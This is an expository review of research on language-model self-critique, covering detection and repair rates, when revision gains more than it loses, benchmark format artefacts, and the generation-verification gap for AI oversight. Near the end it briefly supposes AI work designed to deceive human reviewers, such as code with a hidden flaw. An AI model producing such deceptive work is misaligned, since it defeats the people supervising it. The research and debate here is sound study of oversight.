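# When language models can usefully criticise their own work

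## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a text it receives. Its answers contain errors, and one easy remedy is to give an answer back to the same model and ask what is wrong with it. *Self-critique* means a model's assessment of its own output, with or without a stated reason and a revision. *Intrinsic self-correction* means that the model revises its output with no outside help (no tests, tools, answer key or second model). Self-critique matters to people who supervise AI systems because they can read only a small part of what such systems write. The main question is at what scale, and under what other conditions, models detect their own errors better than they avoid them, because this determines how far supervisors can rely on self-critique.

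*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several exchanges in which a model reviews its own answer. In one, Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice and arrived at nine bags and $18. When the researchers told it to review its answer and find problems, it responded that there was a mistake, recalculated 12 bags and gave the correct cost, $24.

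The same instruction could also do harm. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 over 30 days. On review, it kept the daily cost of $2.50 but halved the number of days for no good reason, and changed the answer to $37.50. On a third problem, about sheep, it apologised for a mistake it had not made and then repeated its correct answer. Models also often miss their real mistakes. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. ChatGPT had got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so it must have missed at least three quarters of its errors.

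### Four abilities that come apart

People use "checking" loosely to cover four abilities. *Detecting* is judging that something is wrong. *Locating* is finding the step where it goes wrong, normally the first such step, since the fault carries into later ones. *Stating* is saying what the fault is, and *repairing* is producing a correct answer. In the gift-bag case, GPT-3.5 detected and repaired the error but stated it falsely. It attributed the error to its assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem specifies, and never mentioned the actual fault, the double discount.

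A model's ability to detect its errors can differ widely from its ability to repair them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school maths problems and tested detection and repair with separate prompts. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions (82%) but repaired only 45 (27%). Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 15 of its 148 wrong solutions (10%) but repaired 43 (29%). Haiku probably repaired many of them by solving the problem afresh, without recognising the earlier error.

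To study locating mistakes separately from correcting them, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, named the right step (or correctly reported no mistake) in 53% of cases. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) likewise describes models that do well on word problems but struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location and let it continue from just before the mistake. In multistep arithmetic, this corrected 18% of the wrong answers, but restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected 11%, so more than half of the improvement could be had by just trying again.

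How much it helps to know an error's location is less settled than that paper's title suggests. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repaired 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a trained detector also pointed to the suspect words, which is a small gain. By contrast, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models restarting before the first error reached a right answer 2.7 times as often as models restarting after it. The results may differ because Samanta and colleagues removed everything from the suspected step onward, whereas GPT-4o-mini still had its whole faulty solution to work from. Errors that are easier to find may also be easier to fix, which would inflate the figure of 2.7.

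### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on what already stands on the page, including any mistakes, and in ordinary use nothing on the page disappears.

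The choice of token usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes less probable ones. *Sampling* several answers means running the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature above zero and collecting the results. When Huang and colleagues took the most common of nine answers from GPT-3.5, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76.7% to 88.2% without any critique. A self-critique method that uses nine calls to the model should beat that figure before anyone credits the critique.

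*Scale* can mean the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested have between 3 billion and 120 billion. Scale can also mean *pre-training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's first, general training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that, in this stage, developers expose models to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using specialised chips. The two measures tend to rise together, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained briefly.

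*Post-training* is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They may train it further on selected examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in maths and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning models* have learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This complicates the question, because a reasoning model may already have criticised and corrected its work in the chain of thought before giving its "first" answer. If so, it has fewer mistakes left to find when asked to check that answer.

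### Why make an error that one can see?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer does not give the correct answer at once. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) split this question into why the model makes the error and why it does not correct it immediately.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the model cannot erase what it has written. They trained models on artificial maths problems in which quantities depend on one another. The typical mistake was to start a sentence with "Define" and the name of a quantity before working out the others it depended on. Before the model wrote the name, its computation was spread across many quantities. Afterwards, it focused on that one, and the missing values became easier to detect, a few words too late. The model could then correct itself only by writing that the last sentence was wrong. Models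 have had few examples of such corrections to learn from, because authors usually delete their mistakes before publishing.

This kind of hindsight doesn't help with some errors. A model that never learned a fact lacks it when checking as well as when answering. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, makes the general point that self-critique degrades when critic and author share the same blind spots. So the answer to the puzzle depends on the error, and any advantage of checking over producing must come from a difference between the two tasks.

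### Measuring detection

Suppose a model has answered ten arithmetic problems and got six right. It then looks at each answer again and gives it a score, which is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

| | Scores on review |
|---|---|
| Six right answers | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Four wrong answers | 0.75, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 |

If the model flags every answer that scores below 0.5, it flags three of the four wrong answers, so the *detection rate*, written h, is 75%. It also flags one of the six right answers, so the *false-alarm rate*, f, is about 17%. Moving the cut-off to 0.78 would catch all four errors but produce two false alarms, raising f to 33%. Neither rate means much without the other. Li's figure of 82% for GPT-3.5 is a detection rate given without a false-alarm rate, so it could reflect skill at spotting errors or a habit of answering "incorrect". Samanta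 and colleagues report an h of 75.7% and an f of 25.1% across all the checks in their experiment.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer scores higher in 21 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Scores that carry no information about correctness give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the proportion of right answers.

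### A comparison that does not work

Comparing the percentage of problems a model solves with the percentage of answers it judges correctly does not show whether it "detects errors better than it avoids them", because guessing works better for judging than for solving. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard sums and then judges 60% of its answers correctly. Almost nobody gets a long sum right by guessing, so the 30% reflects real ability. But a model that judged its answers by coin flip would be right about 50% of the time, and one that called every answer wrong without reading any of them would be right 70% of the time, which is better than the 60% the model achieved.

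The general relation is simple. If a is the share of answers that are right, then

accuracy of the verdicts = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

A model that labels all its answers "correct" has h = 0 and f = 0, and the accuracy of its verdicts equals a, its accuracy on the task. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore score 90% as a checker of its own work without detecting any errors.

When most solutions are wrong, a model can score well as a critic by calling all of them wrong. In the collection that Tyen and colleagues built, 85% of the solutions in most tasks had wrong final answers. They scored the models' verdicts with a weighted F1, an average that takes both misses and false alarms into account, and calling every solution wrong earned 78 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored between 73 and 80 on multistep arithmetic, depending on the prompt, which is hard to distinguish from the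 score for rejecting everything. Overall accuracy can also hide a weakness when errors are rare. Ye and colleagues used their models' internal states to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute, and these predictions were 99% accurate across all quantities. But when the model had made a mistake, its internal states showed this only about 60% of the time.

AUROC removes the effect of guessing from the checking score, but an AUROC of 0.7 and a success rate of 30% are still in different units. A sounder test is whether the model's verdicts can raise the accuracy of the final answers, either by helping to select among several samples (the idea behind the formal *generation-verification gap*) or by guiding a revision that fixes more answers than it spoils.

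### Optimism, doubt and a partial recovery

By that standard, the early results looked excellent. Madaan and colleagues had models criticise and rewrite their own output on seven tasks, from dialogue to code, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, although the gain in maths was at most 0.2. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported 91% on a programming benchmark where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%. On its question-answering task, however, the model was told after each attempt whether its answer matched an answer key. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested revision with and without such a key on school maths. When they used the key to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. Newer models do better, though unevenly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction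 Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. All five improved on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, with Mistral Large rising from 35% to 65%. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 ended slightly worse than they began. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of the logic puzzles, but in up to 13% of the multiple-choice questions.

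## When revision gains more than it loses

When a model revises its answers, it corrects some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. Its accuracy rises only if it corrects more than it spoils, which depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

### Counting gains and losses

As before, a is the share of answers that are right at the start, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model revises only the answers it flags. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of flagged wrong answers that revision makes right, so the gain is (1 − a)·h·r. The *damage rate*, d, is the share of flagged right answers that revision makes wrong, so the loss is a·f·d. Therefore:

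change in accuracy = (1 − a)·h·r − a·f·d

Accuracy rises when

h/f > a·d / ((1 − a)·r)

The ratio h/f is how many times more likely the model is to flag a wrong answer than a right one. The other side, a/(1 − a), is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 1 when the model is right half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

Suppose a checker flags half of the wrong answers (h = 0.5) and a tenth of the right ones (f = 0.1), and revision repairs 40% of the flagged wrong answers but spoils 80% of the flagged right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are right at first, the checker flags 25 wrong answers, of which revision repairs 10, and five right answers, of which it spoils four. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If 80 are right at first, the same checker flags 10 wrong answers, of which revision repairs four, and eight right answers, of which it spoils 6.4 on average. Accuracy then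 falls by 2.4 percentage points.

| Initial accuracy | Gain | Loss | Net change | h/f needed (actual: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 4.0 | +6.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 5.6 | +0.4 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.4 | −2.4 | 8 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 7.6 | −6.6 | 38 |

There is therefore no single model size at which self-correction starts to help. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the better its checker must be for revision to break even, so a larger model needs a better checker. The same model can also gain from revision on hard problems and lose from it on easy ones.

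Several groups published this calculation in 2026. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) combined h·r into one correction rate and f·d into one corruption rate. Reitich pointed out that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for spoiling more than one right answer in 19. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) used the four-rate form for chemistry, where r can be the limiting factor. If a model never learned a rare compound's identity, trying again will almost never produce the right answer, so better detection does not improve accuracy.

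The formula is exact for the answers used to measure the rates, but the rates can change with the task and even the prompt. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28. When the prompt also contained material from another model, it broke 100. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also found a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones when researchers changed the prompt or its examples.

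A model could raise h/f by flagging only its most doubtful answers, but it would then catch few errors, so revision could improve accuracy only slightly. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives a simulated case with 74% initial accuracy, a repair rate of 28% and a damage rate of 96%, where h/f must exceed 9.8 for revision to help. A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.80 can reach that ratio with a strict enough cut-off, but accuracy can rise by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

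Repeating the revision doesn't escape the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to a level that does not depend on where it started. In the notation used here, the level is

h·r / (h·r + f·d)

For the checker in the example, this is 0.20/0.28, or 71%. Accuracy moves towards that level over repeated revisions, rising if it starts at 50% and falling if it starts at 80%. Yang and colleagues compared the predicted curves with five rounds of revision by eight models and found a close fit. But their prompt only asked the question again, so they tested re-answering more than critique.

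Recent results in mathematics show how much the gain from revision depends on the correction rate. *BiVerify* (2026) compared three methods on the same 1,190 answers, of which 543 were right. All three made about 4% of the right answers wrong. Two methods that check answers with programs corrected 9% and 12% of the wrong answers, for net gains of 41 and 56 answers. The third, BiVerify itself, corrected 40%, for a net gain of 239 answers, or 20 points. At BiVerify's rates, revision would still lower accuracy if the initial accuracy were above about 91%.

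### Why the early models got worse

The experiments by Huang and colleagues in 2023 are the best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from three sets: 1,319 school maths problems, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and 100 questions that require several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 on samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. GPT-4 also answered the third set, but the other two did not. After two rounds, every model scored lower than it had with its first answers on every set it was given.

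The size of the loss varied widely. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% in maths, while Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after its first revision of the multiple-choice answers, so it must have spoiled about half of its right answers even if it corrected no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant to the question, and that an instruction to find problems pushed the model towards one of them. Llama 2's maths score after one round also varied with the wording of the review prompt. The three prompts tested gave 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0%, all below its starting score.

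GPT-4's maths result shows how little a strong model can gain from revising its answers. It first got 191 of 200 problems right, so spoiling nine of those answers, under 5%, would cancel out the gain from repairing all nine errors. After one round of revision it had 183 right. Reitich worked out that it must have spoiled between eight and 17 right answers and repaired between none and nine wrong ones. The published totals do not narrow this down, so GPT-4 may have been quite good at repairing its errors and still have lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 had more room to improve, since about a quarter of its maths answers were wrong. It kept its first answer 75% of the time, and when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

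The formula also explains why an answer key made self-correction look so effective. If the software stops the revision whenever the answer is right, f is zero and accuracy cannot fall. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so replacing each answer the key marked wrong with a random untried option would have raised accuracy to about 88% in two rounds, which means most of the gain could have come from the key.

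Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier studies had made self-correction look better than it was. One was to ignore the extra calls to the model. In multi-agent debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's maths answers and reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, about five points below a simple majority vote over nine answers. The other was to use a poor first prompt. Madaan and colleagues had asked for text that used 20 to 30 given words, but their first prompt did not clearly require *all* the words, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the initial text covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

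The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) also found that the early literature showed no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those whose answers break into parts that can be checked separately.

### When the revision only repairs the format

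Benchmarks for language models usually use software to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the software finds no answer, perhaps because the model reached its length limit before finishing, it marks the response wrong. A revision may therefore change the mark from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, without any change in the model's conclusion.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of self-correction comes from this. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4 with 12 billion, in 29 combinations of model and task (a few differed only in the wording of the review prompt). The tasks included maths, code, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions. Each model answered, then reviewed its reasoning up to twice, with an instruction to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep the answer. The researchers split the total change in accuracy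 into three parts that add up exactly:

- the *content change*, from questions where the software could read both the first and the final answer
- the gain from answers that were unreadable at first and readable and right after revision
- the loss from right answers that became unreadable.

In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the two format effects together were typically larger than the content change. The 9B model gained 14.5 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 13.8 of them came from answers that had become readable. Format could also make revision look harmful. With an early set of prompts, models often ran out of space during the revision, and the 4B model lost 6.8 points in school maths, 6.5 of them through format. With better prompts, it gained 1.0 point. Some of the losses that Huang and colleagues reported may have had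 the same cause, but it's impossible to tell from their published totals.

An answer that becomes readable after revision may also have changed in substance. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had written before and after revision, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and let the model produce only a valid option letter or number, so that every answer was readable. If format explained the apparent gains, the total effect should shrink towards the content change. It did, and the difference between the total effect and the content change fell by a median of 71%.

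That median is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers ran the test on 14 combinations but calculated the median only for those where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable. They report eight of these in the text but show only six in the table. The remaining gap was also largest where the original gains had been largest. The 9B model's gain of 14.5 points shrank to 5.3, well above the 0.7 points of measured content change. Either the models improved some of the unreadable answers, or asking for a final answer gave them a small second chance. Format is the main cause of these gains but may not be the only one.

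With format set aside, the smaller and larger models failed to improve for different reasons. On three matched tasks, the 0.8B and 2B models changed a median of 11.5% of their readable answers, and in five of six cases the changes lowered accuracy on balance, by up to 5.3 points. The 4B and 9B models changed a median of 0.5%, and Gemma-4 changed none on its three tasks. In the formula, the loss term was therefore significant for the small models, while gain and loss were both close to zero for the larger ones. Short factual questions were an exception, with a content gain of 3.0 points for the 4B model and 0.7 for the 9B model.

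The contrast between sizes depends on only four models. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so the most extreme division would match the split by size one time in three by chance. Chen and colleagues report that figure alongside a much smaller p-value from an analysis of individual answers.

They also calculated the lowest AUROC at which a model could gain at least one point by accepting revisions only when its confidence in the first answer was low. The 0.8B model needed 0.84 on a set of science questions and had 0.65. On the general-knowledge test it needed 0.78 and had 0.52, barely above guessing. The 2B model came closest, with 0.74 on school maths, where it needed 0.76. In the other three small-model cases, no AUROC would have been enough. The larger models sometimes had useful confidence scores but little to gain from them, because even perfect selection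 could have added at most about 3.6 points over the better of always revising and never revising. Only the 9B model on short factual questions had both a good enough score and some room to gain. When the researchers fixed the confidence score and cut-off in advance and tried them on new questions, the gain was half a point.

Finally, they tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion parameters. Revision raised accuracy by between 8 and 27.5 points in five tests, with a net content change of exactly zero in each. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so the content figures cover only the half to three quarters of questions where both answers could be read, and these may well have been the easier ones. The company hosting Hy3 withdrew free access partway through, which left one test at 153 of 200 questions and another without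 any data. These results are a reason to distrust large headline gains, but they are little evidence of whether very large models can correct their reasoning.

### Do better models leave harder errors?

This section has so far treated the repair rate as fixed, but it could fall as models improve. Li tested three models on 500 school maths problems and found that the strongest repaired the smallest share of its errors, which he called an accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and repaired 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and repaired 29.1%. The repair rates are shares of all wrong answers, flagged or not.

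Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model may fix an arithmetic slip by recalculating, but if it misread the problem, it is likely to misread it again. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but Li had each model classify its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem is unlikely to classify that error correctly.

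The sample of errors is also small. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. If the answer key had a few mistakes, they would count as errors that no revision could fix, and they would lower the measured repair rate most for the model with the fewest errors. The study includes no newer, stronger models.

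*Variation in Verification* (2025), in which 15 models each judged answers written by 15 models, better supports part of the idea. As the writers became more capable, the judges caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers but recognised right answers slightly more often. Stronger writers also made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. These comparisons keep the judge the same, whereas in self-critique the judge improves along with the writer, so the experiment alone cannot show which effect is larger. Li's detection rates do not follow accuracy either, since DeepSeek's, at 57%, lies between GPT-3.5's 82% and Haiku's 10%.

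Even if all three models repaired errors equally well, DeepSeek would have much less to gain because it made fewer errors. It repaired five answers and already had 470 right, so spoiling just over 1% of those would have cancelled its gain. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 and would have had to spoil 13% of its right answers to cancel its gain. Li never asked the models to revise right answers, so nobody knows whether any of the three would have improved overall. The same limitation applies to his most encouraging result, that up to three rounds of checking and solving again repaired 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Haiku's.

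Li also asked each model to locate its error and then gave it that location as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper's table shows DeepSeek's rate rising from 16.7% to 26.7%, a difference of three answers, although the paper says that hints hurt all the models. Tyen and colleagues found that correct locations helped, so the most likely reason for the two falls is that GPT-3.5 and Haiku picked the wrong step and then stuck to it.

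### The task matters as much as the model

In a June 2026 study of five newer models, Stav and colleagues counted every change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing the first count by the number of initially wrong answers gives the combined rate h·r in the formula, and dividing the second by the number of initially right answers gives f·d. The logic puzzles in the table require finding true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. The multiple-choice questions come from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

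| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple choice | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |

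Claude Haiku 4.5 had plenty of errors to repair on the multiple-choice questions, but it spoiled right answers at almost twice the rate at which it repaired wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved from much higher starting points because it rarely spoiled right answers. A given rate of spoiling does more harm when initial accuracy is high, because there are more right answers to spoil, but some strong models keep the rate low enough to gain from self-correction.

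To see which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to have larger average gains, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16 points, while movie recommendations lost 4. Initial accuracy alone barely correlated with the gain, presumably because repair and damage differed so much between tasks. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* likewise found that in programming, whether GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a failed attempt depended overwhelmingly on the task.

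Some models revise even when they have no good reason to. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and all of them improved.

Two features of the design probably make the gains look larger than they are. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. Their revision prompts added no facts about the problem, but some added a method. For the logic puzzles, they first asked the model for values that satisfy every clause, and in the revision prompt they also told it to check the clauses one by one. A better first prompt might have produced part of Mistral Large's 30-point gain.

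## Why checking might be easier than producing

In the tests by Stav and colleagues, models tended to gain most from revision on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Many AI researchers expect something like this in general. They argue that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so a model should be able to improve its work by checking it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Mind the Gap*.

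### What the gap measures

A *generator* answers each question many times, and a *verifier*, which may be the same model, scores every answer. Software then discards the answers with low scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy this adds:

gap = J(G[V]) − J(G)

Here J(G) is the average accuracy of the generator's answers, and J(G[V]) is their average accuracy after filtering. G[V] multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on the verifier's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In simple filtering, the weight is 1 for scores above a cut-off and 0 for scores below it.

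A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*. If aₓ is the accuracy on question x before filtering and bₓ the accuracy after it, then

relative gap = average over all questions of (bₓ − aₓ) / (1 − aₓ)

Suppose a model answers one question ten times and gets it right four times. It then checks the ten answers and accepts five, of which three are right. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Accuracy could have risen by at most 60 points, so the relative gap is one third.

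A perfect checker would have kept only right answers and scored 100%. The *sampling headroom* is therefore 60 points, of which the model gained 20 and missed 40. Some researchers call the missing 40 points the generation-verification gap and talk about closing it. From here on, "gap" means the points gained, so a large gap is a good sign about the checker rather than a bad one.

The relative gap can be misleading too, because it gives most weight to questions the model has nearly mastered. If filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 100% on one question and leaves it at 10% on another, the average gain is 5 points out of a possible 50, but the average relative gap is 50%. If accuracy on the first question fell from 90% to 80% instead, that would count as a relative gap of −100% on that question.

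In the notation of the previous section, the share of accepted answers that are right is

a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h′), where h′ = 1 − h

This is larger than a whenever h is larger than f, so filtering needs only an h/f above 1 to help. In the earlier example, a model with 80% initial accuracy needed an h/f of 8 before revision helped. Filtering can work with a lower ratio because throwing away a right answer does no harm while others remain.

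To improve its results by choosing among its own answers, a model must be able to tell which answers to the same question are better. A model that gives high scores to all its answers on easy questions and low scores to all its answers on hard ones may have an excellent overall AUROC and still gain nothing, because it can't make that distinction. If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, no checker can improve accuracy on that question by choosing among them.

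### The argument step by step

The case for self-improvement has four steps:

1. A model's answers to the same question vary, and some are better than others.
2. Checking an answer is easier than producing a right one.
3. The model can therefore tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.
4. Keeping the answers it approves, or training it on them, therefore makes it more accurate.

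The first step is usually true when the model samples its answers, though not on every question. The fourth follows from the third by the arithmetic above, as long as the model distinguishes between answers to the same question. With training, the trained model must also match the accuracy of the filtered answers. Song and colleagues warn that training can also raise accuracy just by teaching the model the required answer format, so they measure the gap before training.

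The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. Even if checking is the easier task, h and f depend on the particular model, which may never have learned to check. Step 2 also isn't strictly necessary, because filtering helps even with a poor checker, such as one that flags 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

Step 2 is more plausible for some kinds of task than for others. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic tasks, and each gives a different reason to expect checking to be easier than producing.

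### Computation and short certificates

The clearest cases come from mathematics. If somebody multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes the result, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). The two primes are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that makes an answer quick to check.

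A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in P if an algorithm can also find the answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.

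This supports step 2 for some tasks, but we can't infer much from it about a given model. The classes describe how the best algorithm's worst-case running time grows with problem size, whereas a model works on particular problems of a particular size, using the skills it has learned. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Sudoku as an example, and a Sudoku solution is trivial to check if you know how. But most of the models that Song and colleagues tested could not improve their accuracy on small Sudokus by checking their own solutions.

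Certificates are also one-sided. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none. Approving a program means claiming that all of it is correct. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but which anyone can quickly check is working. That check covers only whether the pages load and the buttons do what they should, so it would miss a security hole. In self-critique, a specific complaint such as "line 12 divides by zero" is therefore much easier to confirm than the verdict "no errors found".

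Sometimes producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. The writer can stick to simple programs, while the checker must handle any program it is given. The checker can cope by rejecting anything that isn't obviously right. It will then reject more correct answers, which is acceptable when there are plenty of other samples to choose from, but not when the only good answer is complicated.

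### Is evaluation easier in general?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that checking is easier than producing in areas far beyond mathematics. He was interested in having AI systems do research on AI alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people want, while humans evaluate the results. He pointed out that spectators can see who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers also spend much less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it, and Leike thinks firms would stop assessing it if the assessments were worthless.

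His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

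The other examples also have limits. A scoreboard shows who is ahead, but judging whether a particular chess move is good can require nearly as much skill as finding it. Leike notes that the market for nutritional supplements is full of poor products because buyers would need a laboratory to test them.

Leike accepts several other exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted file contains one. When he repeated this point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify them but only the holder of a secret key can produce them. Leike also expects evaluation to be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting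 it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he limited his claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about", and he counts alignment research among them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the exceptions are the usual case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, who shares much of Leike's optimism about delegating work. Wentworth predicts that close research into almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or carpet, would reveal flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He bought these things anyway because he didn't know what to look for. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix such flaws, and he expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

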